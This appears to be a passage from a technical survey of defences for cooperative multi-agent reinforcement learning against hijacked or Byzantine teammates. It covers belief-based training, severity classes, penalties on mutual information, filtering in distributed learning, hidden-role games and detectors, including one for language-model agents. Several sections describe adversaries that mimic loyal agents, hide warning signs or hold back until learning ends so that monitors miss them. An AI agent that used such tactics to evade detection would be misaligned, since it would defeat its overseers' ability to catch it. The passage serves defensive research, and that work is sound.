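Each player in a Bayesian game has a type, which is private information about what it wants or can do. The types are drawn at random before play begins, from a probability distribution that all the players know, called the prior. Each player then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities, raising the probability of a type when another player acts as that type would. The updated probabilities are the player's belief. In the simplest case, a teammate has two possible types, loyal and hostile.

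### A warning sign

Suppose the third agent is hostile with probability 0.2. Before choosing a plan, the loyal agents may see a warning sign, such as an odd detour. The sign appears for 90% of hostile agents and 10% of loyal ones. Out of 100 third agents, the numbers are:

| | Sign | No sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 18 | 2 |
| Loyal | 8 | 72 |

If the sign appears, the belief that the third agent is hostile rises from 0.2 to 18/26, or 0.69. If it doesn't appear, the belief falls to 2/74, or 0.03. The joint plan is better whenever this belief is below 0.4, so the loyal agents should choose the pair plan after a sign and the joint plan otherwise. Their average reward is then

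0.26 × 6 + 0.72 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 = 8.76.

| What the loyal agents do | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always choose the pair plan | 6 |
| Always choose the joint plan | 8 |
| Follow the sign | 8.76 |
| Choose with full knowledge of the third agent's type | 9.2 |

False alarms about loyal agents account for 0.32 of the remaining gap of 0.44, and undetected hostile agents for 0.12.

An adversary that knows how the team reacts will try not to show the sign. If it shows the sign only 10% of the time, as often as a loyal agent does, the sign carries no information, but the team still reacts to false alarms. Following the sign then earns 7.8, less than the 8 from always choosing the joint plan. Following it is better only if hostile agents show it more than about 27% of the time.

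The usual solution concept for such games is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's policy is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from Bayes' rule and the policies the players use. If the adversary can hide the sign without any loss, the loyal agents can't follow it in equilibrium. They ignore it and earn 8, and the adversary shows it at most 27% of the time.

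Beliefs therefore help most when an adversary can't do much harm while behaving like a loyal agent. Kazari and Dán cite their own earlier experiments, in which more harmful attacks generally looked more abnormal to the other agents.

### Beliefs about which teammate is hijacked

Li, Guo and colleagues, who developed the AMI attack, also built a defence based on beliefs. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), they give each agent type 0 if it is loyal and type 1 if it is hijacked. Types stay fixed during an episode, and at most one agent is hijacked. The loyal agents don't know which agent is hijacked, or whether any agent is.

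M3DDPG's single max-min policy treats every other agent as hostile. Li and colleagues compare two less pessimistic objectives. Let θ be the combination of types, H an agent's history and V_θ the team's return when the types are θ:

ex ante: maximise the average of (min V_θ), weighting each θ by its prior p(θ);
ex interim: maximise the average of (min V_θ), weighting each θ by the belief p(θ | H).

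Both objectives take the minimum over the adversary's policies, so they assume that a hijacked agent does as much harm as it can. They differ in whether the team updates its belief about each possible hijacking as evidence comes in. With the original warning sign, an ex ante team keeps its belief at 0.2 and always chooses the joint plan, while an ex interim team follows the sign.

Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy against the worst adversary of every type. The proof relies on the belief converging to the true type. However, a StarCraft battle may end before the belief converges, and if an adversary behaves exactly like a loyal agent, its actions provide no evidence of its type.

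The ex ante objective is also weaker than it needs to be. Before the task, a team could agree to use the pair plan after a sign and the joint plan otherwise. This rule has the highest average reward under the prior, and agents can follow it without calculating beliefs. A policy with memory might learn such a rule from rewards alone, so experiments are needed to test whether explicit beliefs help.

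The EIR-MAPPO algorithm can't apply Bayes' rule exactly because a deployed agent doesn't have the other agents' policies. Instead, it trains a recurrent neural network that uses the agent's own history to estimate its belief about which agent is hijacked. During training in simulation, the hijacked agent's identity is available to correct the network's estimates. The belief is an extra input to the agent's policy, and the algorithm trains the policies, the belief network and the adversary together.

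Half of the training episodes have no adversary. In the other half, one agent is hijacked, and each agent is equally likely to be chosen, so each member of a team of four is hijacked in one in eight episodes. The convergence proof requires the adversary to learn faster than the team. A higher learning rate for the adversary could make training unstable, so Li and colleagues updated the adversary more often instead.

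They tested EIR-MAPPO on three tasks:

- In a repeated game with two agents, one state rewards matching actions and the other rewards different ones. Against a hostile partner, the loyal agent can do no better than act at random.
- In Level-Based Foraging (LBF), four agents work together to collect food on a grid. Li and colleagues switched off collisions so that a hijacked agent couldn't simply block the others.
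- In a SMAC battle, four marines face three. Without the hijacked marine, the two sides are equal in number.

After training, they froze each team and trained a new adversary to control each agent in turn. Under these attacks, EIR-MAPPO's reward was close to the most a team could get, and about the same as that of a version that was given the true types. Without an attack, it did about as well as ordinary MAPPO. Averaged over a wider range of threats, including random actions and altered observations, its reward was about 6% above the baselines in the repeated game and in LBF, and 25% above them in the SMAC battle.

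The SMAC battles show how a false cue can mislead a team without beliefs. One team had trained with EAR-MAPPO, which is EIR-MAPPO without the beliefs. When its hijacked marine advanced, two half-healthy marines retreated, apparently because they mistook it for an ally coming to help. A badly injured marine was left exposed and died. In an EIR-MAPPO team, a healthy marine moved forward to protect two injured ones, and the team concentrated its fire.

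The comparison with EAR-MAPPO may not isolate the effect of beliefs. According to the settings Li and colleagues list, the belief network has memory but the policy networks do not, so removing the belief network also removes the agents' memory of what their teammates have done.

### Sorting attackers by severity

Agents trained with EIR-MAPPO form beliefs about who is hijacked, but the adversary they train against always tries to minimise the team's reward. Kazari and Dán object to max-min training partly because it is poorly suited to adversaries with other aims, and they designed BATPAL to prepare for a wider range of behaviour. In their model, a hijacked agent's type is its private reward function, so there are infinitely many types. Teammates can't see this reward, but its effect on a fixed team is measurable.

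BATPAL first trains a reference team with ordinary MAPPO. The severity of an attacker is the share of the possible damage that it does to this team:

severity = (V_max − V) / (V_max − V_min).

V is the reference team's return with the attacker in question, V_max its return without an attack, and V_min its return under the worst attack. For the SMAC map 2s3z, which has two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, Kazari and Dán set V_max to 15.3 and V_min to 4. An attacker that lowers the reference team's return to 11 has a severity of (15.3 − 11) / (15.3 − 4), or 0.38.

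BATPAL divides the scale into K classes of equal width. With K = 4, a severity of 0.38 falls in class 2, which runs from 0.25 to 0.5. Kazari and Dán prove a limit on regret, or the shortfall from the best reply to the attacker. If a team uses the max-min policy for class k against any attacker in that class, its regret is at most

(k / K) × (V_max − V_min).

| Severity class | Limit on regret in 2s3z with K = 4 |
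|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 5.65 |
| 3 | 8.48 |
| 4 | 11.3 |

With only one class, the limit is 11.3 for every attacker, so the classes give a better guarantee against mild attackers. But the proof assumes that agents can see the full state, and it covers a separate policy for each class and hijacked agent, whereas a BATPAL team has to infer both during the task. The theorem is also not evidence that BATPAL's training improves a team, because the reference team satisfies the same limit without any robust training. By the definition of severity, an attacker in class k can't lower the reference team's return by more than this amount, and no team can earn more than V_max.

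### Training one attacker per class

For each class, BATPAL trains an attacker to lower the return of the team in training as much as possible while keeping the attacker's severity against the reference team within the class. This requires two copies of the task. The attacker plays with the team in training in one copy and with the frozen reference team in the other, where BATPAL estimates the attacker's severity. A penalty rises steeply as the attacker approaches the edge of its class. If the attacker leaves the class, BATPAL leaves the harm to the team in training out of its updates until the attacker is back inside.

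A class 2 attacker in 2s3z must keep the reference team's return between 9.65 and about 12.5. The return of the team in training has no such limit, so the attacker may do that team much more damage.

Attackers from different classes must also behave differently to some extent. Kazari and Dán prove that the average difference between two attackers' policies is at least (1 − γ)²/2 times the squared difference between the reference team's returns. When γ is 0.99, this factor is 0.00005, so the guaranteed difference in behaviour may be small.

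A recurrent belief network estimates which agent is hijacked and how severe the attack is. With five agents and four severity classes, there are 20 kinds of attack, plus the case with no attacker. Each training step draws one of these cases and updates the team, the belief network and, if there is an attacker, the attacker for that severity class. At most a fifth of training has no attacker, compared with half for EIR-MAPPO.

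### How well BATPAL protects a team

Kazari and Dán compared BATPAL with EIR-MAPPO and two other robust methods, Gen-Maxmin and RAP. In Gen-Maxmin, the attacker does as much harm as possible half of the time and cooperates otherwise. RAP trains against a population of worst-case attackers. They also trained teams against each attacker with knowledge of its type, which gives a rough idea of what is achievable. The table shows the percentage of battles won in 2s3z.

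| Attacker | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | Ordinary MAPPO | Known type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| BATPAL's, class 1 | 66 | 49 | 84 | 79 | 58 | 96 |
| BATPAL's, class 2 | 55 | 12 | 18 | 39 | 11 | 94 |
| BATPAL's, class 3 | 60 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 73 |
| BATPAL's, class 4 | 70 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 73 |
| EIR-MAPPO's | 38 | 20 | 4 | 17 | 0 | 65 |
| Gen-Maxmin's | 50 | 15 | 64 | 47 | 8 | 69 |
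| RAP's | 51 | 19 | 1 | 58 | 0 | 64 |
| ACT | 72 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0 | 75 |
| DYN-1 | 52 | 27 | 12 | 21 | 10 | 83 |
| DYN-2 | 71 | 56 | 57 | 74 | 38 | 90 |

The last three attackers are the best test, because none of the methods had trained against them. ACT tries to minimise the team's reward. DYN-1 and DYN-2 also try to look normal, and DYN-2 puts more weight on looking normal than DYN-1 does. Against ACT, BATPAL won 72% of battles, twice as many as EIR-MAPPO, while ordinary MAPPO won none. BATPAL came within 3 percentage points of the team that knew the attacker's type, but against DYN-1 it was 31 points behind.

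RAP was slightly better against DYN-2, and both RAP and Gen-Maxmin were clearly better against BATPAL's own class 1 attacker. Kazari and Dán's figures don't support their claim that BATPAL almost always beats the other robust methods against the attackers those methods trained with. Over four tasks and three rival methods, the rival did better against its own attacker in 5 of the 12 comparisons. On two further StarCraft maps, the rival did better in 3 of 6, with one tie. In a battle with 11 marines, BATPAL won 29% of the time against EIR-MAPPO's attacker, compared with 51% for EIR-MAPPO.

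In 2s3z, BATPAL fell furthest behind the known-type team against mild attackers. The gap was 30 points for class 1 and 39 for class 2, but 13 for class 3 and 3 for class 4. Mild attackers may be harder to recognise, which would fit the trade-off between harm and abnormality, but the other three main tasks don't show this pattern.

EIR-MAPPO also seemed more conservative in Kazari and Dán's tests than in Li and colleagues'. In LBF without an attack, it scored 0.59 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.97 for ordinary MAPPO and 1.00 for BATPAL. Kazari and Dán used a different LBF map with five agents, so EIR-MAPPO's good results without an attack may not carry over between maps.

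Kazari and Dán describe a fixed list of ten attack policies for their tests, which suggests that all the teams faced the same attackers. If so, the results don't show how well a BATPAL team would hold up against a new attacker trained specifically to defeat it. The reported win rates also have no margins of error.

### What the beliefs and the classes contribute

Kazari and Dán changed parts of BATPAL to see which ones mattered. The table again shows the percentage of battles won in 2s3z.

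| Version | No attack | ACT | DYN-1 | Gen-Maxmin's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BATPAL | 98 | 72 | 52 | 50 |
| No belief | 96 | 33 | 30 | 36 |
| True type instead of a belief | 100 | 34 | 42 | 39 |
| Four fixed attackers | 94 | 42 | 14 | 19 |

Removing beliefs sharply reduced win rates under attack. But as with EIR-MAPPO, the policy network had no memory of its own, so removing beliefs also removed the team's memory.

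Agents given the attacker's true type were also less robust to new attackers than agents that estimated it, even though the true type is more accurate. Kazari and Dán explain that the type covers the severity of an attack but not how the attacker behaves. Two attackers of the same type may need different responses, but an agent trained with the true type has learned only one response per type. An estimated belief changes with the attacker's behaviour, so it may contain useful information that the type leaves out. In cooperative navigation, agents given true types did better than agents using beliefs against DYN-1, scoring 0.78 instead of 0.67, but worse against ACT and Gen-Maxmin's attacker.

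The fixed attackers were varied, having been trained to strike different balances between doing harm and looking normal. Teams trained against them still did poorly, even against DYN-1, an attack from the same family. This is evidence for using attackers that keep learning, but the experiment also replaced the severity classes, so either change could explain the result.

BATPAL's robustness can depend heavily on the number of classes. Against ACT in 2s3z, it won 16% of battles with three classes, 72% with four and 79% with five. With three classes, it would have done worse than EIR-MAPPO. Kazari and Dán conclude that four classes are usually enough, but a designer would have to check this for each task. Each additional class also requires another attacker network. In 2s3z, training BATPAL with four classes took 2.8 times as long as training ordinary MAPPO, while training EIR-MAPPO took 2.5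 times as long.

Several hijacked agents are harder to handle than one, because the team needs a belief about every possible group of them. A team of ten has 120 possible groups of three. Kazari and Dán trained a ten-unit StarCraft team for this case. With two units hijacked, the team won 32% of battles under ACT. With three hijacked, it won none under ACT or the other methods.

### Detecting a compromised agent

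BATPAL and EIR-MAPPO use beliefs only to choose actions. A detector instead labels an agent as compromised, so that its teammates or a human operator can exclude it. In 2020, Lin and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, having agents estimate one another's rewards or action values from behaviour and look for a teammate that doesn't seem to share the team's goal.

*A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes a detector that learns to classify agents as compliant or defective from their sequences of actions and rewards. A simple rule may be enough in some cases, such as flagging any agent that takes more than its quota of a shared resource. The approach assumes that agents break rules to earn more reward and that their actions and rewards reveal this. A saboteur's reward is usually hidden, so a detector would have to rely on the saboteur's actions.

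Detectors for language-model agents can also use the model's internal activations. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) profiles the activations of agents known to be normal and flags any agent whose activations differ too much from the profile. The profile can be updated with data from agents that pass the test, and doing so gradually limits the damage if a compromised agent passes. This method requires access to each agent's internals, whereas a drone may see only another drone's movements.

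The value of any detector depends on how rare hostile agents are. With the original warning sign and a prior of 0.2, 69% of the agents that show the sign are hostile. If only 1% of agents are hostile, this share drops to about 8%, and a team that excluded every agent showing the sign would mostly exclude loyal ones. At that 1% rate, the loyal agents in the example should choose the joint plan even after seeing the sign.

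A lack of warning signs doesn't prove that a team is safe. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* proves that if hidden adversaries hold back while a team is learning, the team's feedback may not reveal how badly its policy would do against the worst attack.

### Strangers who may be hostile

EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL agents learn how their teammates normally behave by training with them. In ad hoc teamwork, agents work with partners they have not trained with. Fujimoto and colleagues give the example of power plants run by different organisations, whose control agents might need to work together without retraining.

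Many ad hoc methods already infer a partner's type from its actions, but they usually assume that it shares the team's goal. Adding a hostile type makes mistakes harder to interpret. In the two-plan example, suppose 30% of newcomers are unskilled and reach the meeting place 70% of the time, hostile newcomers never reach it, and the rest always do. The third agent has just missed a meeting. If 10% of newcomers are hostile, the joint plan is now worth only 3.3 on average, so the team should switch to the pair plan. If 1% are hostile, the joint plan is worth 6.3, and the team should try it again. The right response to the same mistake therefore depends on the prior, and there may be no data to estimate that prior for strangers.

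A clever hostile newcomer would turn up a few times first to earn trust. The team earns 10 each time, which the adversary does not want, but accepting this may be worthwhile if failing to turn up later does much more damage.

Fujimoto and colleagues add that real teams are often open, with agents joining and leaving during a task. They argue that researchers need to specify how often adversaries join, how varied they are and how the reward accounts for their number and type. They propose a research agenda and do not test a method. A belief network like BATPAL's would probably need retraining for open teams, since it might misclassify a newcomer's unfamiliar behavior as sabotage.

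### Hidden roles

Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (*Hidden-Role Games*, 2023) studied an extreme form of this problem in games where a minority of players secretly work against the rest. One example is the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to vote out the mafiosi hidden among them. Only the hostile players know everyone's role. Carminati and colleagues also mention a chess experiment in which a player has two advisers, one of whom wants the player to lose. Ignoring both advisers prevents sabotage but wastes the honest adviser's help.

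A variation on the running example shows how much reward loyal agents can lose when they don't know whom to trust. Exactly one of the three agents is hostile, each with equal probability, and the loyal agents don't know which. Any two loyal agents can carry out the pair plan, but each agent must commit to one partner. If the roles were public, the loyal agents would choose each other and earn 6. With hidden roles, they can agree beforehand that agents 1 and 2 will work together. This succeeds only if agent 3 is hostile, so the average reward is 2.

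If the hostile agent talks and chooses partners exactly as a loyal agent would, it gives no sign of its role before the plan fails, so neither discussion nor beliefs about which agent is hostile can improve this. At most one pair of agents can choose each other, and that pair includes the hostile agent two-thirds of the time.

Carminati and colleagues define the best strategy in hidden-role games by splitting each player into two who share a name. One acts if the player is loyal and the other acts if the player is hostile, and everyone else sees only the name. A hidden-role equilibrium is a team-maxmin equilibrium of this larger game, so the loyal players choose their strategy first and the hostile players respond with full knowledge of it.

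If the hostile players had to commit first, the loyal players could agree on a password that the hostile players didn't know and use it to identify one another immediately. In the example, they would then earn 6 instead of 2. A hijacked team member would normally know the password, so the pessimistic order, in which the loyal players commit first, suits deployed teams.

Some hidden-role games can still be solved exactly in polynomial time. Carminati and colleagues give an algorithm for games with a fixed number of players, private communication, and a single adversary controlling fewer than half of the players. They first imagine a trusted mediator. Loyal players tell the mediator everything they know, the mediator recommends an action to each player, and loyal players follow the recommendations. Hostile players can lie, but only by making reports that some loyal player might have made.

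Cryptographic protocols can then replace the mediator, as long as most players are honest. Carminati and colleagues used this approach to compute exact equilibria for five- and six-player versions of Avalon, another hidden-role party game, with more than 10⁵⁶ situations in which a player might have to act. The players' messages in these solutions may look nothing like ordinary conversation. Drones that learn about one another only from their movements couldn't run these protocols. In most games without private channels, finding the best strategy is at least NP-hard or coNP-hard, so experts don't expect a fast general method.

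## Defences that train no adversary

Training against an adversary takes computing time, and the team may still fail against attacks it did not see in training. Some methods therefore train no adversary. One group limits how strongly agents react to what they observe, so a hostile teammate has less influence over them. Another protects the learning process in teams whose members learn by exchanging estimates over a network.

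### Penalising dependence on history

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* proposes MIR3, which trains a team in ordinary cooperative episodes but subtracts a penalty from its reward:

reward used for learning = r − λ × I(h; a).

Here h stands for the agents' histories, a for their actions, and λ for the weight of the penalty. I is mutual information, the measure that AMI adapts, and it measures how much knowing the agents' histories reduces uncertainty about their actions. It is 0 both for an agent that always takes the same action and for one that acts at random. Neither is penalised, so the ordinary reward has to make the agent prefer a useful routine to random behaviour. Computing I exactly is intractable, so MIR3 trains a network to estimate an upper bound on it. Since only the reward changes, the method works with any cooperative learning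 algorithm.

A hijacked agent's actions change the state its teammates observe, and so affect their histories. The penalty makes each teammate's actions depend less on its history, so the teammate should react less to the hijacked agent. The penalty also keeps each agent's policy close to its average behaviour. In StarCraft, moving towards enemies and shooting them is useful in most situations, so an agent that falls back on those habits when a teammate is hijacked may still fight well.

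### What the proof assumes

The paper also argues that the penalty raises a lower bound on robustness. The quantity it wants to maximise is

return without an attack + average worst-case return over all possible groups of hijacked agents,

plus terms that reward randomness in the team's policy. It proves that this quantity is at least the expected total of r − λ × I in episodes without an attack. Training could then raise the guaranteed minimum without ever simulating an adversary. The proof needs several assumptions:

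- Loyal agents choose each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value, and adversaries do the same with the values reversed.
- Averaged over all possible attacks, every history is equally likely. The paper concedes that this may not hold in every environment and that the bound can be loose.
- The reward under attack is never negative. The paper doesn't state this, but its derivation drops that reward from the sum, which is valid only if the reward can't fall below zero. This fits SMAC, where units earn points for damage and kills.

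Without that reward, the bound does not measure how well the team performs during an attack. A lower bound can also rise while the true value stays the same. Support for MIR3 therefore comes mostly from its experiments.

### When reacting less does harm

In the example with two plans, suppose the loyal agents see whether the third agent sets off for the meeting place. If it always does so in training, a policy that follows its movements and a policy that ignores them both choose the joint plan every time. Both earn 10 and have zero mutual information, so the penalty doesn't favour either one.

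Now suppose the third agent is loyal but unreliable, and in training it visibly stays away 20% of the time.

| Loyal agents' policy | Reward in training | Mutual information, both agents | Reward if a hostile third agent openly stays away | Reward if it sets off and stops short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the third agent's movements | 9.2 | 1.44 bits | 6 | 0 |
| Always choose the joint plan | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
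| Always choose the pair plan | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With a small λ, the agents follow the third agent's movements. When λ exceeds about 0.83, the penalty outweighs the benefit of following, and they switch to always choosing the joint plan. They then earn less both in training and against an adversary that openly stays away. They never switch to the safe pair plan, because both fixed plans avoid the penalty and the joint plan earns more. Reacting less to teammates helps only if agents fall back on a safe plan.

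### Penalising sudden changes

ERNIE, which Bukharin and colleagues introduced in 2023, penalises a policy that changes a lot when its input changes a little. The penalty has the form

λ × max over δ of D(π(o + δ), π(o)), with δ no larger than ε,

where o is an observation and D measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities. At each update, the algorithm searches for the small change δ that alters the policy most, then adjusts the policy to reduce the effect. It does look for a worst case, but only within ε of the true observation, and it trains no adversarial policy.

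Suppose a robot turns right if its neighbour's position is above 0.50 and left otherwise. If the neighbour is at 0.52 but the robot observes 0.47, its choice reverses. Under a smoother policy, the probability of turning right could equal the neighbour's position, so the same error would lower that probability only from 52% to 47%. But if turning right is correct at 0.52, the smoother policy makes the wrong turn 48% of the time even without an error. Smoothing therefore worsens performance wherever the best action changes abruptly, as when a robot must give way to another at a junction.

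Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, adapted a related penalty from single-agent learning that avoids some of this drawback. A QMIX agent's values can change without harm as long as the same action keeps the highest value. The penalty is computed on the altered observation that gives some other action the largest lead over the correct one. If the correct action is then worth 4.8 and another 5.5, the penalty is 0.7. Training reduces the penalty until the correct action leads by a chosen margin, after which it falls no further.

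Both penalties suit sensor errors and altered observations. A hijacked teammate can cause much larger changes, for instance by standing on the other side of the map, and limiting how strongly agents react to small changes guarantees little about how they react to large ones. The MIR3 paper also objects that ERNIE, like M3DDPG, treats every agent as a possible adversary, which can make a team too pessimistic or leave it poorly protected.

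### What the experiments show

The MIR3 paper compares its method with ERNIE, M3DDPG, ROMAX and ROM-Q, which prepares for each possible set of hijacked agents. The researchers froze each trained team and trained a new adversary to take over each of its agents in turn. Losing one unit made the StarCraft battles unwinnable, so the researchers gave the teams extra units, such as four marines against three. On all six maps, MIR3 teams withstood the attacks better than the others, whether they learned with MADDPG or QMIX. MIR3 teams also did better when there were two adversaries.

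In the battle of four marines against three, ordinary MADDPG marines followed the adversary's lead, walked forward without shooting and died. Most of the robust teams other than MIR3 ignored the adversary but no longer concentrated their fire. MIR3 marines ignored the adversary and still concentrated their fire. With nine marines against eight, all the teams did worse, and even MIR3 marines sometimes failed to shoot at the same enemy.

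The researchers also used a gathering task like the one in the AMI experiments, again with one of ten real robots hijacked. MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than the best alternative's. Its robots gathered without following the adversary, while under each of the other robust methods the adversary misled at least one robot. In simulation, ordinary robots had learned to form a tight group and wait for the rest, so they kept waiting for the adversary, which never came. MIR3's simulated robots chased it instead, although they had never met an adversary in training. The real robots didn't show this behaviour.

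The benefit depends heavily on λ. In one StarCraft battle, values up to 0.0005 made the team more robust and even slightly improved its results without an attack. Above 0.0005, both robustness and results without an attack collapsed, because the agents could no longer use what they had observed. This supports a mild penalty, but tests on SMAC may underestimate its harm. Ellis and colleagues found that a memorised routine wins on several SMAC maps, so agents there can ignore much of what their teammates do. In a task where one agent has to tell another what it has seen, the harm might begin at a lower λ.

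MIR3 had some advantages in the comparison. Its developers ran all the tests, and they tuned λ for each learning algorithm and task, partly using results under attack. ERNIE kept the same settings throughout, although it also gains from tuning, as discussed in the section on how robustness is measured. Choosing λ from results under attack requires an adversary for testing, even if training does not.

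MIR3 adds little training time. In the gathering task, a training epoch took 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.61 for plain MADDPG, 1.57 for ERNIE and between 2.16 and 2.82 for the other three methods. According to the paper, worst-case training may still be better when a task has only a few possible threats, since the adversary can then explore each of them properly.

### How one agent can steer shared learning

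The methods so far assume a central trainer with access to every agent's data. Distributed learning has no such trainer, and each agent observes only its own reward. The agents therefore have to share what they learn to find the policy that maximises the average of all agents' rewards. Each agent repeatedly updates its estimate using its own reward, then moves that estimate towards its neighbours' estimates.

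A single Byzantine agent can exploit the second step. Suppose three honest agents have the estimates 4, 5 and 6, and a fourth agent always sends 100. If the honest agents take the mean, they all move to 28.75, then to 46.56 and 59.92, closing a quarter of the remaining gap each round and approaching 100. Their own rewards pull their estimates back towards the honest values, but perhaps not for long. In QD-learning, the weight on new rewards shrinks faster than the weight on neighbours' estimates. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) builds on this method.

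A trimmed mean discards the F lowest and F highest values and averages the rest, where F is the number of Byzantine agents it allows for. With F = 1, trimming 4, 5, 6 and 100 leaves 5 and 6, whose mean is 5.5, and the result would be the same if the 100 were a million.

Some error remains. The honest mean is 5, but the attacker can push the result up to 5.5 by sending 6 or more, or down to 4.5 by sending 4 or less. It can also send different numbers to different agents. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) describes a second problem. Each agent trims on its own, so agent A may accept agent B's value while B rejects A's. Some agents' rewards then count for more than others' in what should be an equal average. An honest agent whose reward differs from the rest is especially likely to lose influence on that average.

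An agent needs at least 2F + 1 values to have any left after trimming. The network usually has to meet a stricter condition, (2F + 1)-robustness. This requires that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains a member with 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside it. Since an agent discards at most 2F values, that member always keeps at least one from outside, which stops the groups from settling on different estimates. A fully connected team needs at least five agents to meet this condition for F = 1, so the four agents in the example are too few. Checking the condition in a general network is coNP-complete, so it is impractical for large ones.

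### What honest agents can't find out

With private rewards, better filtering can't remove the error altogether. Suppose three agents report rewards of 4, 5 and 9. If all are honest, the average is 6. If the third is lying, the honest agents' average is 4.5, and if the first is lying, it is 7. The reports are the same in all three cases, so no rule can always give the right answer.

Both of Lee and Panagou's papers cite a general impossibility result from 2024 by Hairi, Fang and colleagues, but they word it differently. In the introduction to the first paper, from April, Lee and Panagou write that exact evaluation of the honest agents' average reward is generally impossible under Byzantine attacks. In the second, from September, they write that learning optimal policies is generally impossible. The first wording is narrower and therefore safer, because an error in the average doesn't always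 change which policy is best.

Lee and Panagou avoid the problem by assuming that every agent is honest and that the attacker can corrupt only the links between them. Every false message is then a corrupted version of a true one, and intact copies of the true message can arrive by other routes.

### Counting copies of a message

The April method, FRQD-learning, has two rounds of communication at every time step:

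1. Each agent sends its Q-value and its identity number to its neighbours.
2. Each agent discards messages with suspicious identity numbers and relays the rest to its own neighbours.
3. For every other agent, the receiver counts identical copies of the value it is supposed to have sent. It accepts a value only if at least 3F + 1 copies agree.
4. The receiver updates its estimate with the accepted values, including those from agents two links away.

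F is the number of links the attacker can corrupt in each round. A corrupted link affects the agents at both ends, so up to 2F agents may receive a false value in the first round and relay it. The attacker can insert another F false copies in the second round. At most 3F copies can therefore be false, so a value with 3F + 1 matching copies must be true.

For honest copies to arrive as well, a pair of agents needs 6F + 1 separate routes of at most two links. In the networks the proof covers, each pair has either that many routes or none, and the pairs that have them connect the whole team. Two agents therefore always accept each other's values or always reject them, which removes the one-sided exchange that trimming causes. Checking this condition takes time proportional to the cube of the number of agents.

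Lee and Panagou prove that all the agents learn the optimal values with probability 1 if the condition holds at every time step and the agents keep trying every action in every state. They tested the method, FRQD-learning, on ten simulated robots that had to assign a pair of robots to each of six tasks. The attacker corrupted one random link per round by inserting the value 10,000. FRQD-learning found the best pair for all six tasks, whereas an earlier method that filters out extreme values found it for only two.

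The September paper extends the idea to actor-critic learning, in which the agents exchange the parameters of their value and reward estimates. In that paper, F is the total number of one-way transmissions the attacker can corrupt in a time step, over both rounds. The table compares the requirements in the two papers' experiments, using the smallest networks their construction allows.

| | April, F = 1 | September, F = 1 | September, F = 2 |
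|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted transmissions allowed per time step | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Matching copies needed | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Routes needed between two agents | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Links among ten agents, out of 45 | 42 | 24 | 35 |

So the April network was almost fully connected. The September method needs fewer links for F = 1, but this is at least partly because it assumes a weaker attacker.

Under the September guarantee, the agents' estimates converge to the same limits as without an attack. Their policies converge to a point where small changes bring no improvement, as is usual for actor-critic methods, though better policies may exist. The proof requires estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features. In the experiment, ten agents had to form a circle around a landmark, and they used small neural networks instead. Over five training runs, the method matched the reward of a team not under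 attack, for both F = 1 and F = 2. Teams that used trimmed means, with or without an additional defence, earned visibly lower rewards. This suggests the method also works outside the conditions of the proof, at least in this task.

Both papers also assume that every agent sees the full state and everyone's actions, which agents in a Dec-POMDP do not. The assumption that agents are honest matters more, because it excludes a hijacked member. Honest agents could also use a simpler defence. If they can sign their messages cryptographically, a receiver can reject an altered message without counting copies. Signatures wouldn't help with messages that the attacker blocks, so the extra routes would still be useful for those.

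### Hidden members that change their actions

Counting copies of messages doesn't help against the hidden coalition described earlier, whose members change their own planned actions. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, from August 2026, studies how well a central learner can plan for the team over K episodes despite such a coalition. The reward is public, so nobody can lie about a private one. The learner aims for v*, the highest return that a policy can guarantee against the hidden members, and doesn't try to find out what a fully honest team would earn. These two choices avoid the earlier impossibility result, but the paper proves another.

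Let W be the return that the learner's policy guarantees and m the return it can expect against what the hidden members actually do. The learner's shortfall in each episode splits into two parts:

v* − W = (v* − m) + (m − W).

The learner can estimate the first part from its rewards. The second, the response gap, depends on what the hidden members could have done but didn't. In the example with two plans, v* is 6. Suppose the team chooses the joint plan in 100 episodes and a hostile third agent takes part every time. The team earns 10 per episode, 4 more than v*, but its policy guarantees 0. The security shortfall totals 600, which the team cannot detect from its experience.

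A smaller game shows why no algorithm can solve this. The team chooses A or B and earns 1 either way, unless the hidden member sabotages it. In one version, sabotage works only against A, and in the other only against B. If the hidden member never sabotages, the two versions look identical, so any learner will choose the vulnerable action at least half the time, on average, in one of them. The paper proves this can happen even if the learner knows which member is hostile.

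The paper's algorithm keeps the first part of the shortfall small. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its total over K episodes grows at most in proportion to

H² × S × √(A × K),

where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. The average per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. But the constants are large. For two agents with five actions each, ten states and ten steps, the stated bound is no better than the largest possible loss until the team has played more than 500 billion episodes. The algorithm may learn much faster than its bound suggests. It also relies on a planning step that the paper assumes someone can carry out, without giving a fast method for it.

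Randomising gains the team nothing if the hidden members see its plan before they act, but it can be essential if they have to choose without seeing the plan, as in the pennies game.

The full guarantee is strongest when the hidden members do as much harm as they can in every episode, because the response gap is then zero. A real saboteur can weaken the guarantee by behaving well until the team has finished learning, but a simulated adversary has no incentive to do so, which is an argument for training against one.

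## Partners who are selfish rather than hostile

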